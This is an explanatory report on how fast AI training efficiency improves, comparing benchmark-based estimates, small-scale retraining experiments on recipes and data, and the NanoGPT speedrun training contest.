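A low loss on Wikipedia articles is weak evidence that a model can solve a hard math problem or fix a program. On most benchmarks that test such skills, the best models get nearly everything right within a year or two. To track progress for longer, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale.

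The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, much like estimating students' ability when they have taken different exams. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. Results from models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has a capability of 2.65.

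The researchers then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

capability = k × ln F + q,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and q is the quality of the software. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, so most of the difference within a generation should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. Matching last year's capability therefore took e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute.

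That central estimate depends heavily on k. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Including statistical error, the estimates from the three generations range from 1× (no progress) to about 50× a year.

Unlike most studies, this one also estimates frontier progress at fixed compute. If training compute had not grown, q would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). The actual frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. The formula gives the remaining 0.25 if training compute grows by about 4.5× a year, which agrees well with the growth rates above.

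The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, which takes 1.9 years to cross at 0.55 units a year and 3.5 years at 0.3 units a year. The range for the fixed-compute rate gives 2 to 10 years. A real compute cap might make these times longer because it would also limit research compute. The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### Faster rates from recent models

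*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a MIRI study by Aaron Scher, tracks the least training compute needed to reach a given score. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. The slope gives the rate at which the compute needed for that score fell.

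The median slope was 16× a year. Scher got the higher figure of 60× by averaging the slopes, weighting each score by how much he trusted it. In the discussion of the study, he gives slopes for index scores of 30, 35 and 40 that correspond to about 17×, 26× and 17× a year, so the very fast rates do not come from only one score.

But each line is based on only a handful of models, so the estimates can be absurd. Epoch AI notes that the line for a score of 45 implies that the compute needed falls by 30,000× a year. It also notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year. A simpler explanation is that the two companies chose to use different amounts of compute.

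The compute estimates can also be wrong, because many companies don't disclose how much compute they use and outsiders have to infer it from details such as the size of the model and the hardware. If a line covers one year and the compute estimate for its last model is three times too low, the yearly factor is three times too high.

Benchmark scores can also rise more than models' ability to do useful work, because developers can train models on material that resembles the benchmarks, and later models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions themselves. One commenter on the study considers the rate an overestimate partly for this reason. Epoch AI agrees in its review that this should lower the estimates, but not by much, because improvements on benchmarks carry over to other tasks to some extent.

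*Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, also complicate these estimates. Much of that training happens after the main training run, and there is little public information about how much compute it takes. An estimate that leaves out this compute makes the resulting improvement look as if it required none. Reasoning models also use more running compute for each answer. Scher argues that better training for reasoning is still software progress, just as the switch to the Transformer was, but he accepts that the extra running compute may make comparisons with older models unfair.

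Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10× on some science and math benchmarks. For comparison, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the gain from the Transformer at 7×, with an interval from 3× to 46×.

### A best guess of ten times a year

In Epoch AI's February 2026 review, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, guesses that the total training compute needed for a fixed level of performance, including post-training, falls by 10× a year. His 80% interval is 2× to 50×, and he says the guess might change from day to day. The table converts the main estimates to yearly factors.

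| Estimate | Models | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, 2012–2022 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 10× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Language models, many benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Scher, median | Language models, 2023–2025 | 16× | 2× to 200× (80%, for his forecast of 20×) |
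| Ho's guess (2026) | Language models, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The other intervals are 95% intervals. Epoch AI's review gives a much wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5× to 64×, calculated after an update to the data.

The newer estimates are higher, but this doesn't prove that software progress has sped up, because they use benchmark scores instead of loss on ordinary text, and developers can improve those scores with carefully chosen data and post-training. There may have been some real acceleration. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues finds that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. However, these rates include the effect of growing compute, and the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on simulated data that had none.

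People inside AI companies know more about their own methods and compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that software progress was about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is too high, since 4× a year would add up to about 16,000× over the seven years Amodei had been working on such models. (Amodei did say that progress had sped up, so he may not have meant the rate to apply to the whole period.)

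According to the post, he may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%, because more chips are harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%, which the company might record as a 1.5× software gain. But an outsider who assumes 60% use throughout has already counted the same improvement as growth in compute.

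A similar calculation raises doubts about Ho's guess of 10× a year, which is best read as a rate for recent years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a constant 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in network design alone could produce this gain, and thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of it.

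### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

Epoch AI's review also compares two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The review uses older GPT models without reasoning training to see how MMLU scores rise with compute, then estimates how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimate implies a gain in compute efficiency of 2× to 5× a year.

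Over five years, that compounds to between 32× and about 3,100×. If Whitfill's ninefold correction were right and the true rate were only 1.13× a year, the five-year total would be about 1.8×, which is hard to reconcile with such a large difference in scores. The correction therefore seems too large, at least for this benchmark.

The comparison has weaknesses. MMLU came out after GPT-3, so OpenAI could not have prepared GPT-3 for the test, but knew it well when developing gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, which takes extra compute at inference. And if OpenAI used larger models to produce some of its training data, the compute for those models is missing from the total.

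Still, this is closer to frontier progress at fixed compute than most of the other evidence, although by 2025 OpenAI had trained much larger models and had five more years of experiments to learn from.

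## Experiments that retrain old and new recipes at the same small budget

Training the old and new methods today, with the same compute and, if possible, the same data, gives a cleaner comparison than comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. This is too expensive with full-size models, so the experiments use small ones.

Experiments that retrain old and new recipes at the same small budget show smaller gains than the roughly 3× a year that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from published models. The main reason seems to be that some of the most valuable methods save a larger share of compute as the budget grows, so their gains stop growing when the budget is fixed.

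### What retraining controls for

A training *recipe* is everything a developer chooses apart from the amount of compute, including the network's design, the method for adjusting its parameters, and sometimes the data. Gundlach and colleagues trained an older type of network, a 2017-style transformer, and a modern transformer on the same web text. They measured the FLOP directly instead of inferring them from a company's publications.

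One team trained all the models, so the results don't depend on whether the best-funded laboratories also have the best software, which was Whitfill's concern about the published models. The team could also vary compute separately from the recipe, which is rarely possible with historical data.

The retrained older networks don't follow their original recipes exactly. In this test they are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the standard design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM processes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can use any earlier token directly. LSTM recipes of the time used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorize a small dataset. Gundlach and colleagues had plenty of text, so they omitted dropout, which lowered a test network's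 loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

That change makes the old method look better than it did in its day. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so the LSTMs may still perform below their best.

### Changes within the transformer

For their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss they could all reach.

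| Component | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal signals before each step (pre-normalization) | Rescaling them after each step | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which sets the size of adjustments separately for each parameter | SGD, which doesn't | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside the network | GeLU | 1.17× |
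| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

No single change doubles efficiency, and the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the estimates for four of the changes made since 2017 gives 3.55×, but the measured gain from switching from the 2017-style transformer to the modern one was only 1.33×. For the whole step from LSTMs to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

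Removing one component from a modern network can exaggerate what that component contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. The opposite happened with the Go program KataGo, where the separate factors multiplied to much less than the total gain.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Curves fitted to many runs give 1.33× and 7.9×, while individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. The combined gain is below the prediction either way, but the shortfall for the four transformer changes might be fairly small.

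Some improvements are hard to test in such small models. One is *mixture of experts*, which divides parts of a network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token, whereas a *dense* network uses all its parameters every time. Using rough estimates from other studies, Gundlach and colleagues allow 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives about 76×, which is nearly 300 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023.

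### Why the transformer's lead grows with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached with a given amount of compute:

L = 1.9 + A / C^a

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute can remove. A larger exponent a means the rest of the loss falls faster as compute grows. For LSTMs, A is 39.7 and a is 0.067. For the 2017-style transformer, A is 74.9 and a is 0.089.

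Suppose someone trains a transformer with compute C. An LSTM reaches the same loss with compute C′ when

39.7 / C′^0.067 = 74.9 / C^0.089.

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067).

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, or about 0.000077 × C^0.328. It rises with compute because the two exponents differ. If they were equal, C would cancel out and the gain would be the same at every scale.

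| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.72 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14× |
| 10^18 | 3.77 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62× |
| 10^20 | 3.14 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280× |
| 10^22 | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300× |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 4.5, even though neither design changes. Someone who always trains with 10^16 FLOP gets a 14× gain from the transformer only once.

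The smaller changes show no clear pattern of this kind. The 2017-style and modern transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, and so did transformers trained with SGD and those trained with AdamW.

### How to divide a training budget

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the increase into the model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the dataset should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it.

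According to the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, with 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 40 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. At that scale, the Chinchilla rule reaches the same loss as Kaplan's with about 18 times less compute. At 10^20 FLOP, the gain is only 1.2×.

Later studies traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small models in his experiments. It is unclear which developers followed his rule, so the historical gain from abandoning it is hypothetical.

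### The total for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for notable models in 2023. The factors multiply, so the last column shows each factor's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
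| Mixture of experts (2×) and the four smaller changes (1.3×) | 2.6× | 12% |
| All | about 3,360× | 100% |

This total comes to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000× is 6.5 times as large, and better data, better tokenizers or many small improvements might explain the difference.

If the budget stays at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 62 × 2.6, or about 160×. Forethought made a similar calculation from an earlier version of the paper. It found that between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400× for developers whose compute kept up with the historical trend and 155× for those who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed for the same performance halved about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second.

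Nearly all of the progress at constant compute comes from the switch to transformers. A developer who already had a transformer in 2017 and stayed at 10^18 FLOP would have gained only about 2.6× from later changes, not counting better data.

### The rate depends on the old method chosen

Because the gain depends on scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A company might train the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year, using 4.1 times more compute each time, the historical rate for notable models. In the example above, its gain over LSTMs would rise each year by a factor of 4.1^0.328, or about 1.6×. Gundlach and colleagues put the rise at about 63% a year. The gain over dense transformers would stay at 2×, so the rate of progress by that measure would be zero.

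Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the growing value of an old invention. If the company's compute stopped growing, the rate against LSTMs would fall to zero too. A steady trend in published models can therefore seem to come from new ideas when it partly comes from larger budgets.

Ho and colleagues could have mistaken one for the other in their studies. In the study that combined many benchmarks into one scale, they acknowledge that better software might increase the benefit of each extra unit of compute, in which case large budgets would gain more. They leave testing this to future work.

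The result of zero in this example depends on assuming that the gain from mixture of experts is a constant 2×. Forethought cites two studies that estimate the gain at 7× with 10^22 FLOP and 20× with 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute. If they are right, the company would also appear to make progress against dense transformers, but again only while its compute grew.

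### Extrapolating from 29 million parameters

The weakest part of the 3,360× estimate is its extrapolation from small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 60,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents become large errors in the estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding fixed the loss they had measured at 10^16 FLOP. The total then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Changing the exponents without holding that loss fixed gave a range from 17× to more than 2 million×, though some of those curves don't fit the experiments. The total in an earlier version of the paper was 6,930×, about twice the current figure.

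The LSTM curve is the more doubtful of the two. Better settings for large LSTMs might make them improve faster with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on this. Better settings have narrowed a similar gap before. A recent study found only a small difference between SGD and Adam (a close relative of AdamW) for training transformers when the settings were right, though researchers had long believed SGD was much worse. Some earlier studies also found that different network designs improve with compute at about the same rate, but a study of speech models found, as Gundlach and colleagues did, that transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

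The gain from small changes to the transformer might also grow slightly with scale. The modern transformer's scaling curve has an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer. Taken literally, these curves imply that the modern version's gain over the 2017 style grows from about 1.1× at 10^16 FLOP to 2× at 10^22 FLOP.

Estimates are more reliable at compute levels closer to those of the experiments. At the compute levels of 2017, the curves give a transformer gain of about 77×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates 20 to 50× from the original transformer paper. In that paper, the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat an earlier translation model that had used 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. So it is fairly well established that the transformer's gain at 2017 compute levels was well above the 8× or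 so seen in the smallest tests. How much it has grown since then is much less certain.

### Did growing budgets favor these methods?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress so far has mostly favored large budgets. They illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the software and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, better software raises capability until A reaches 10, after which capability stays at 100.

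They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. A laboratory that expects more chips next year has little reason to look for methods that work best without them. If compute stayed limited, researchers might look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. A serious effort could then find larger gains at small budgets than past results suggest.

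Forethought adds that scale-dependence makes the past a poorer guide to future progress in general. If different methods become useful at different budgets, the number available at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at 10^27.

### Small models that gained 3.5×

Sanderson and colleagues ran another set of small experiments and reached nearly the opposite policy conclusion. They used nanoGPT, a simple public program for training models like GPT-2, to train models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They then calculated how many steps a modified version needed to match the original's final loss.

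| Change | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Flash Attention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which shares some calculations to save memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, in which each token looks back at only some earlier tokens | 0.52× | 0.96× |

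The separate gains from the first three changes multiply to 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one. Making the changes together gave almost the full product of their separate gains, unlike the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes "compute-independent" because they help at both sizes, but the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though the result does not show that the gain stays constant as compute grows. The last two rows are also puzzling because both methods reached a lower loss than the original in the larger model, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the paper's own method.

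Sanderson and colleagues argue that restrictions on hardware can't stop AI progress, because some changes to training recipes help even developers with little compute. They cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as further evidence. Gundlach and colleagues instead emphasize that limits on compute could slow software progress substantially.

The two positions are compatible. Sanderson and colleagues also find that the largest historical gains, from transformers and mixture of experts, depended on compute. A 3.5× gain would be valuable to a developer starting from the old recipe. But researchers introduced these three changes between 2016 and 2022, and a developer who already uses them can't get the gain again.

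### Crossing recipes with datasets

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data, partly because loss is a poor way to compare datasets. Loss measures how well a model predicts one particular kind of text, so a model trained on similar text has an advantage.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that this leaves out much of what has improved language models. In his experience, few recent changes to algorithms had a massive effect, and better data outweighed most of them. He points to Qwen3, a 2025 model with almost the same design as Llama 2 from 2023 but far better performance. Qwen3's training dataset was larger and included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's was mostly ordinary web pages. Millidge suggests training old and new recipes on old and new datasets with the same compute, and expects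 the datasets to matter more than the recipes.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment much like this in September 2026. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was filtered from a much larger web crawl by a program trained to recognize useful text.

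Patel and Han trained models with budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. All models used the same tokenizer. At 10^19 FLOP, they found these gains between 2019 and 2025:

| What changed | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

If the separate gains from the new recipe and the new data multiplied, changing both would give about 44×. The measured gain is 15×, only slightly more than from the new data alone. If the three figures are comparable, switching to the new recipe gains just 1.25× when the new data is already in use, compared with about 4× for switching to the new data when the new recipe is already in use.

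Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. At one budget, they trained all 49 combinations and found that adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add up in scores don't have to multiply in compute. If scores rise faster with compute at higher levels of performance, the points gained from a second improvement are worth less compute than they would be if that improvement were made alone. Noise could also explain some of the gap, since each combination was run only once.

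The results for individual years are erratic. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because knowledge of ordinary English web text helps more on the benchmarks. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, a later model than GPT-2, did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget. Other choices of dataset, recipe or benchmark could change the totals considerably.

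A cruder comparison also suggests that better data mattered more than better learning algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at why matching GPT-2 costs so much less than in 2019. The post's guess is that data contributed 8× and learning algorithms 5×, with the rest coming from cheaper hardware and more efficient code.

### Why data may matter less in larger models

Patel and Han expect the balance to shift at larger scales. Much of the research on recipes was meant to make large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. Runs of 10^19 FLOP rarely have these problems, so the 3.7× gain leaves out much of what the newer recipes offer. It also leaves out improvements for handling long texts and running finished models cheaply.

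Filtering data, by contrast, may help small models most. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so poor text crowds out useful text, while a larger model can learn from both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large training run has to repeat many times.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 2026) tested this idea with 670 million tokens of raw web text and five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it took to find the best result. A model with 15 million parameters did better with four of the filtered versions than with the raw text, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with no filter. Large models also benefited from extra web pages with their words in random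 order, perhaps because such pages still show which words tend to occur together.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found a similar reversal for models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the best 10% of the data helped at small budgets, but it did worse than using the unfiltered data once the model had seen each remaining example about 32 times.

Language models trained on most of the web are still far from the point of reversal. Mohri and colleagues predict that a pool of 240 trillion tokens would become more useful unfiltered than filtered at about 10^30 FLOP of training compute. That is roughly 10,000 times the size of current training runs, which Forethought puts at 10^26 FLOP.

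The best filter gets looser well before then. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates the best share of a dataset to keep at different budgets. That share rises from 3% in small runs to 10% at 10^23 FLOP for one dataset, and reaches 30% at the same budget for another.

The gain from strict filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows, unlike the transformer's, which increases. Patel and Han's 12× figure for data probably overstates how much the same filtering would help the largest models. They didn't test other ways of improving data, such as paying experts to write it or generating it with AI.

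### How much of software progress is data?

Gundlach and colleagues account for 3,360× of the estimated 22,000× without any improvement in data, which leaves at most 6.5× for data and everything else. This doesn't necessarily contradict Millidge, because both figures are based on how well models predict general text. Examples of solved math problems could make a model much better at mathematics without helping it much to predict Wikipedia articles.

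Benchmark gains can overstate progress, because targeted data can raise scores more than it raises general ability. Millidge compares this to preparing a child intensively for one exam. He suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but no benchmark tests this.

Part of the disagreement is only about terminology. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as software progress and acknowledges that the common term "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer.

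How developers get their data would matter more under a compute cap. Experts can write new examples without using many chips, although Millidge notes that companies already spend very large sums on this. Synthetic data takes compute to generate, often from a larger model. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from the same web crawl, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from it more carefully.

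## Language models trained or run on a fixed machine

The retraining experiments compared already published recipes. Training contests fix the machine, the data and the target, and let anyone look for a better recipe. In the best-documented contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, the time to train a small language model to the target fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 77 seconds in June 2026. Most of that gain came in the first eight months, largely from methods already in the research literature, and the record has fallen more slowly since.

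Other studies hold fixed the machine that runs a finished model. They mostly show faster progress, but that progress depends partly on larger models that others trained on much bigger machines.

### The rules of the speedrun

Contestants train a model on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's average loss on a reserved part of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, is 3.28 or less. Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, set this target and took 45 minutes to reach it (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*).

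Contestants can change the network, the code, the *optimizer* (the method for adjusting the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment). They can't change the training text or how it is split into tokens. In January 2025 a contestant used a more compact vocabulary to finish in 2.77 minutes, faster than the official record of 2.99, but the run didn't count because it changed how the text was split.

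The loss varies a little from run to run, so contestants usually have to submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the average meets the target. The organizers waive this test for changes that only make the code faster. As a result, up to four records in a row in 2025 turned out to have an average loss of about 3.281, slightly above the target, but the organizers let them stand.

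The clock also leaves out some preparation. Early contestants could use a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but took about 25 minutes of untimed work beforehand. The organizers banned it in February 2025 and retimed the record that stood then, which rose from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes with the same training method.

### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

| Date | Record (minutes) | Main change |
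|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, rotary position encoding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the network |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | A new way of computing attention over long texts |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 | Smaller batches |
| 13 July 2025 | 2.86 | Training batches that start at the beginning of a document |
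| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 | A variant of Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Record number 77 |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Work by the AI developer Recursive SI |

The dates and times up to October 2025 come from Jordan and colleagues, and the figure for March 2026 comes from METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do. The last row is less certain. It comes from a post, listed on Backlist (2026), in which the researcher Yiping Wang reported that Recursive SI cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

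The record fell by a factor of 15.3 between May 2024 and January 2025. That is 3.9 halvings in eight months, or one about every two months. Halving times were much longer in later periods.

| Period | Start (minutes) | End (minutes) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 | 2.93 | 2 months |
| January to July 2025 | 3.00 (retimed) | 2.86 | 7 years |
| July to October 2025 | 2.86 | 2.35 | 12 months |
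| October 2025 to June 2026 | 2.35 | 1.29 | 9 months |

Progress nearly stopped in early 2025 and then partly recovered. From January 2025 to June 2026 as a whole, the halving time was about 13½ months, nearly seven times as long as in the first period.

The main reason seems to be that contestants began with a backlog of published ideas. METR used an AI coding tool to help sort the 77 records by where the idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, ideas that contestants adapted account for 3.0, and ideas they invented account for 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, the Muon optimizer. A third of the later records did.

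By early 2025 the obvious methods were already in use. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists more than a dozen of them and reports that many of the improvements behind the later fall in the record time had not appeared outside the contest. The later halving times are therefore better evidence than the earlier ones of how fast people find new improvements, although some of these may be useful only for this task.

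The yearly rate is also hard to state because the baseline was a copy of a 2019 model, so contestants were catching up on about five years of other people's research. Measured over the 22 months it took, the 31-fold gain is more than 6× a year. Spread over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, it is 31^(1/7), or about 1.6× a year. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds the same rate, measured in FLOP.

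### What made training faster

The next table groups the first 20 improvements, up to January 2025, by main change and multiplies the gains in each group. It is only a rough guide, because many records combined several changes.

| Kind of change | Records | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Network architecture, including attention | 12 | 5.2× |
| Learning rate and batch size (with rotary encoding) | 2 | 1.5× |
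| Optimizer | 2 | 1.4× |
| Low-level code | 2 | 1.3× |
| Numerical precision | 2 | 1.1× |

Gundlach's own classification also ranks architecture first. Many of these changes were simple. In November 2024 a contestant switched to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention efficiently, and the time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. METR estimates that shallow and moderate contributions together produced about 21× of the 31× total.

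Muon is the best-known invention from the contest. Most of a network's parameters form matrices, and an ordinary update to a matrix tends to be large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon makes the update about equally large in every direction. Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating a short calculation five times. If the update has size s in some direction, one round changes it to

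3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

A direction with size 0.1 grows to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. It then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1, as do directions that started out much larger. Jordan and colleagues say that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as one trained with Adam, the standard optimizer, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time.

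Most of the speedup came from training on less text. Karpathy's version trained on 10 billion tokens and the early-2025 version on 0.73 billion, 13.7 times fewer. Training time fell about 15-fold, so processing each token became only about 1.1 times faster. Since low-level code and lower precision alone gave a larger speedup than that, other changes presumably made each token slower to process. Gundlach also finds that improvements that didn't reduce the FLOP count contributed only about 1.1× over the whole contest.

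That is partly because Karpathy's code was already highly optimized. To see what had happened earlier, Gundlach compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 with the cost of Karpathy's 2024 reproduction. After allowing for cheaper hardware and a smaller FLOP count, he attributes the remaining factor of a little over 2 to better use of the chips. He warns that the inputs could easily be off by a factor of four. Better use of the chips also makes it possible to train larger models.

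MLPerf, a benchmark contest now run by the industry consortium MLCommons, gives another measure of gains from systems software. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compares the contest's first two rounds, held about six months apart. The fastest entries with 16 chips became about 1.3 times faster on average, even though some targets had become harder. The paper attributes much of this speedup to better underlying software, but the comparison controls the number of chips more strictly than the type of chip.

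### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

A method that works in a model with 124 million parameters might fail in larger ones. Jordan and colleagues expect this of some speedrun methods, including *logit softcapping*, which limits how extreme the network's raw scores for the next token can get.

The October 2024 version of the program, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. This took $233 of computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code, a gain of 2.5×. The gain on the small model at that time was 3.4× to 3.8×. Most of the gain carried over to the larger model, but most of the records were set after this test.

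A second track of the contest uses a lower target loss of 2.92, which Karpathy's code reached in 5.8 hours with a 350-million-parameter model. In January 2025, simply scaling up the program from the small track cut the time to 29.3 minutes, a 12× speedup, compared with 15× on the small track. By April 2025 the record on the larger track was 24.5 minutes.

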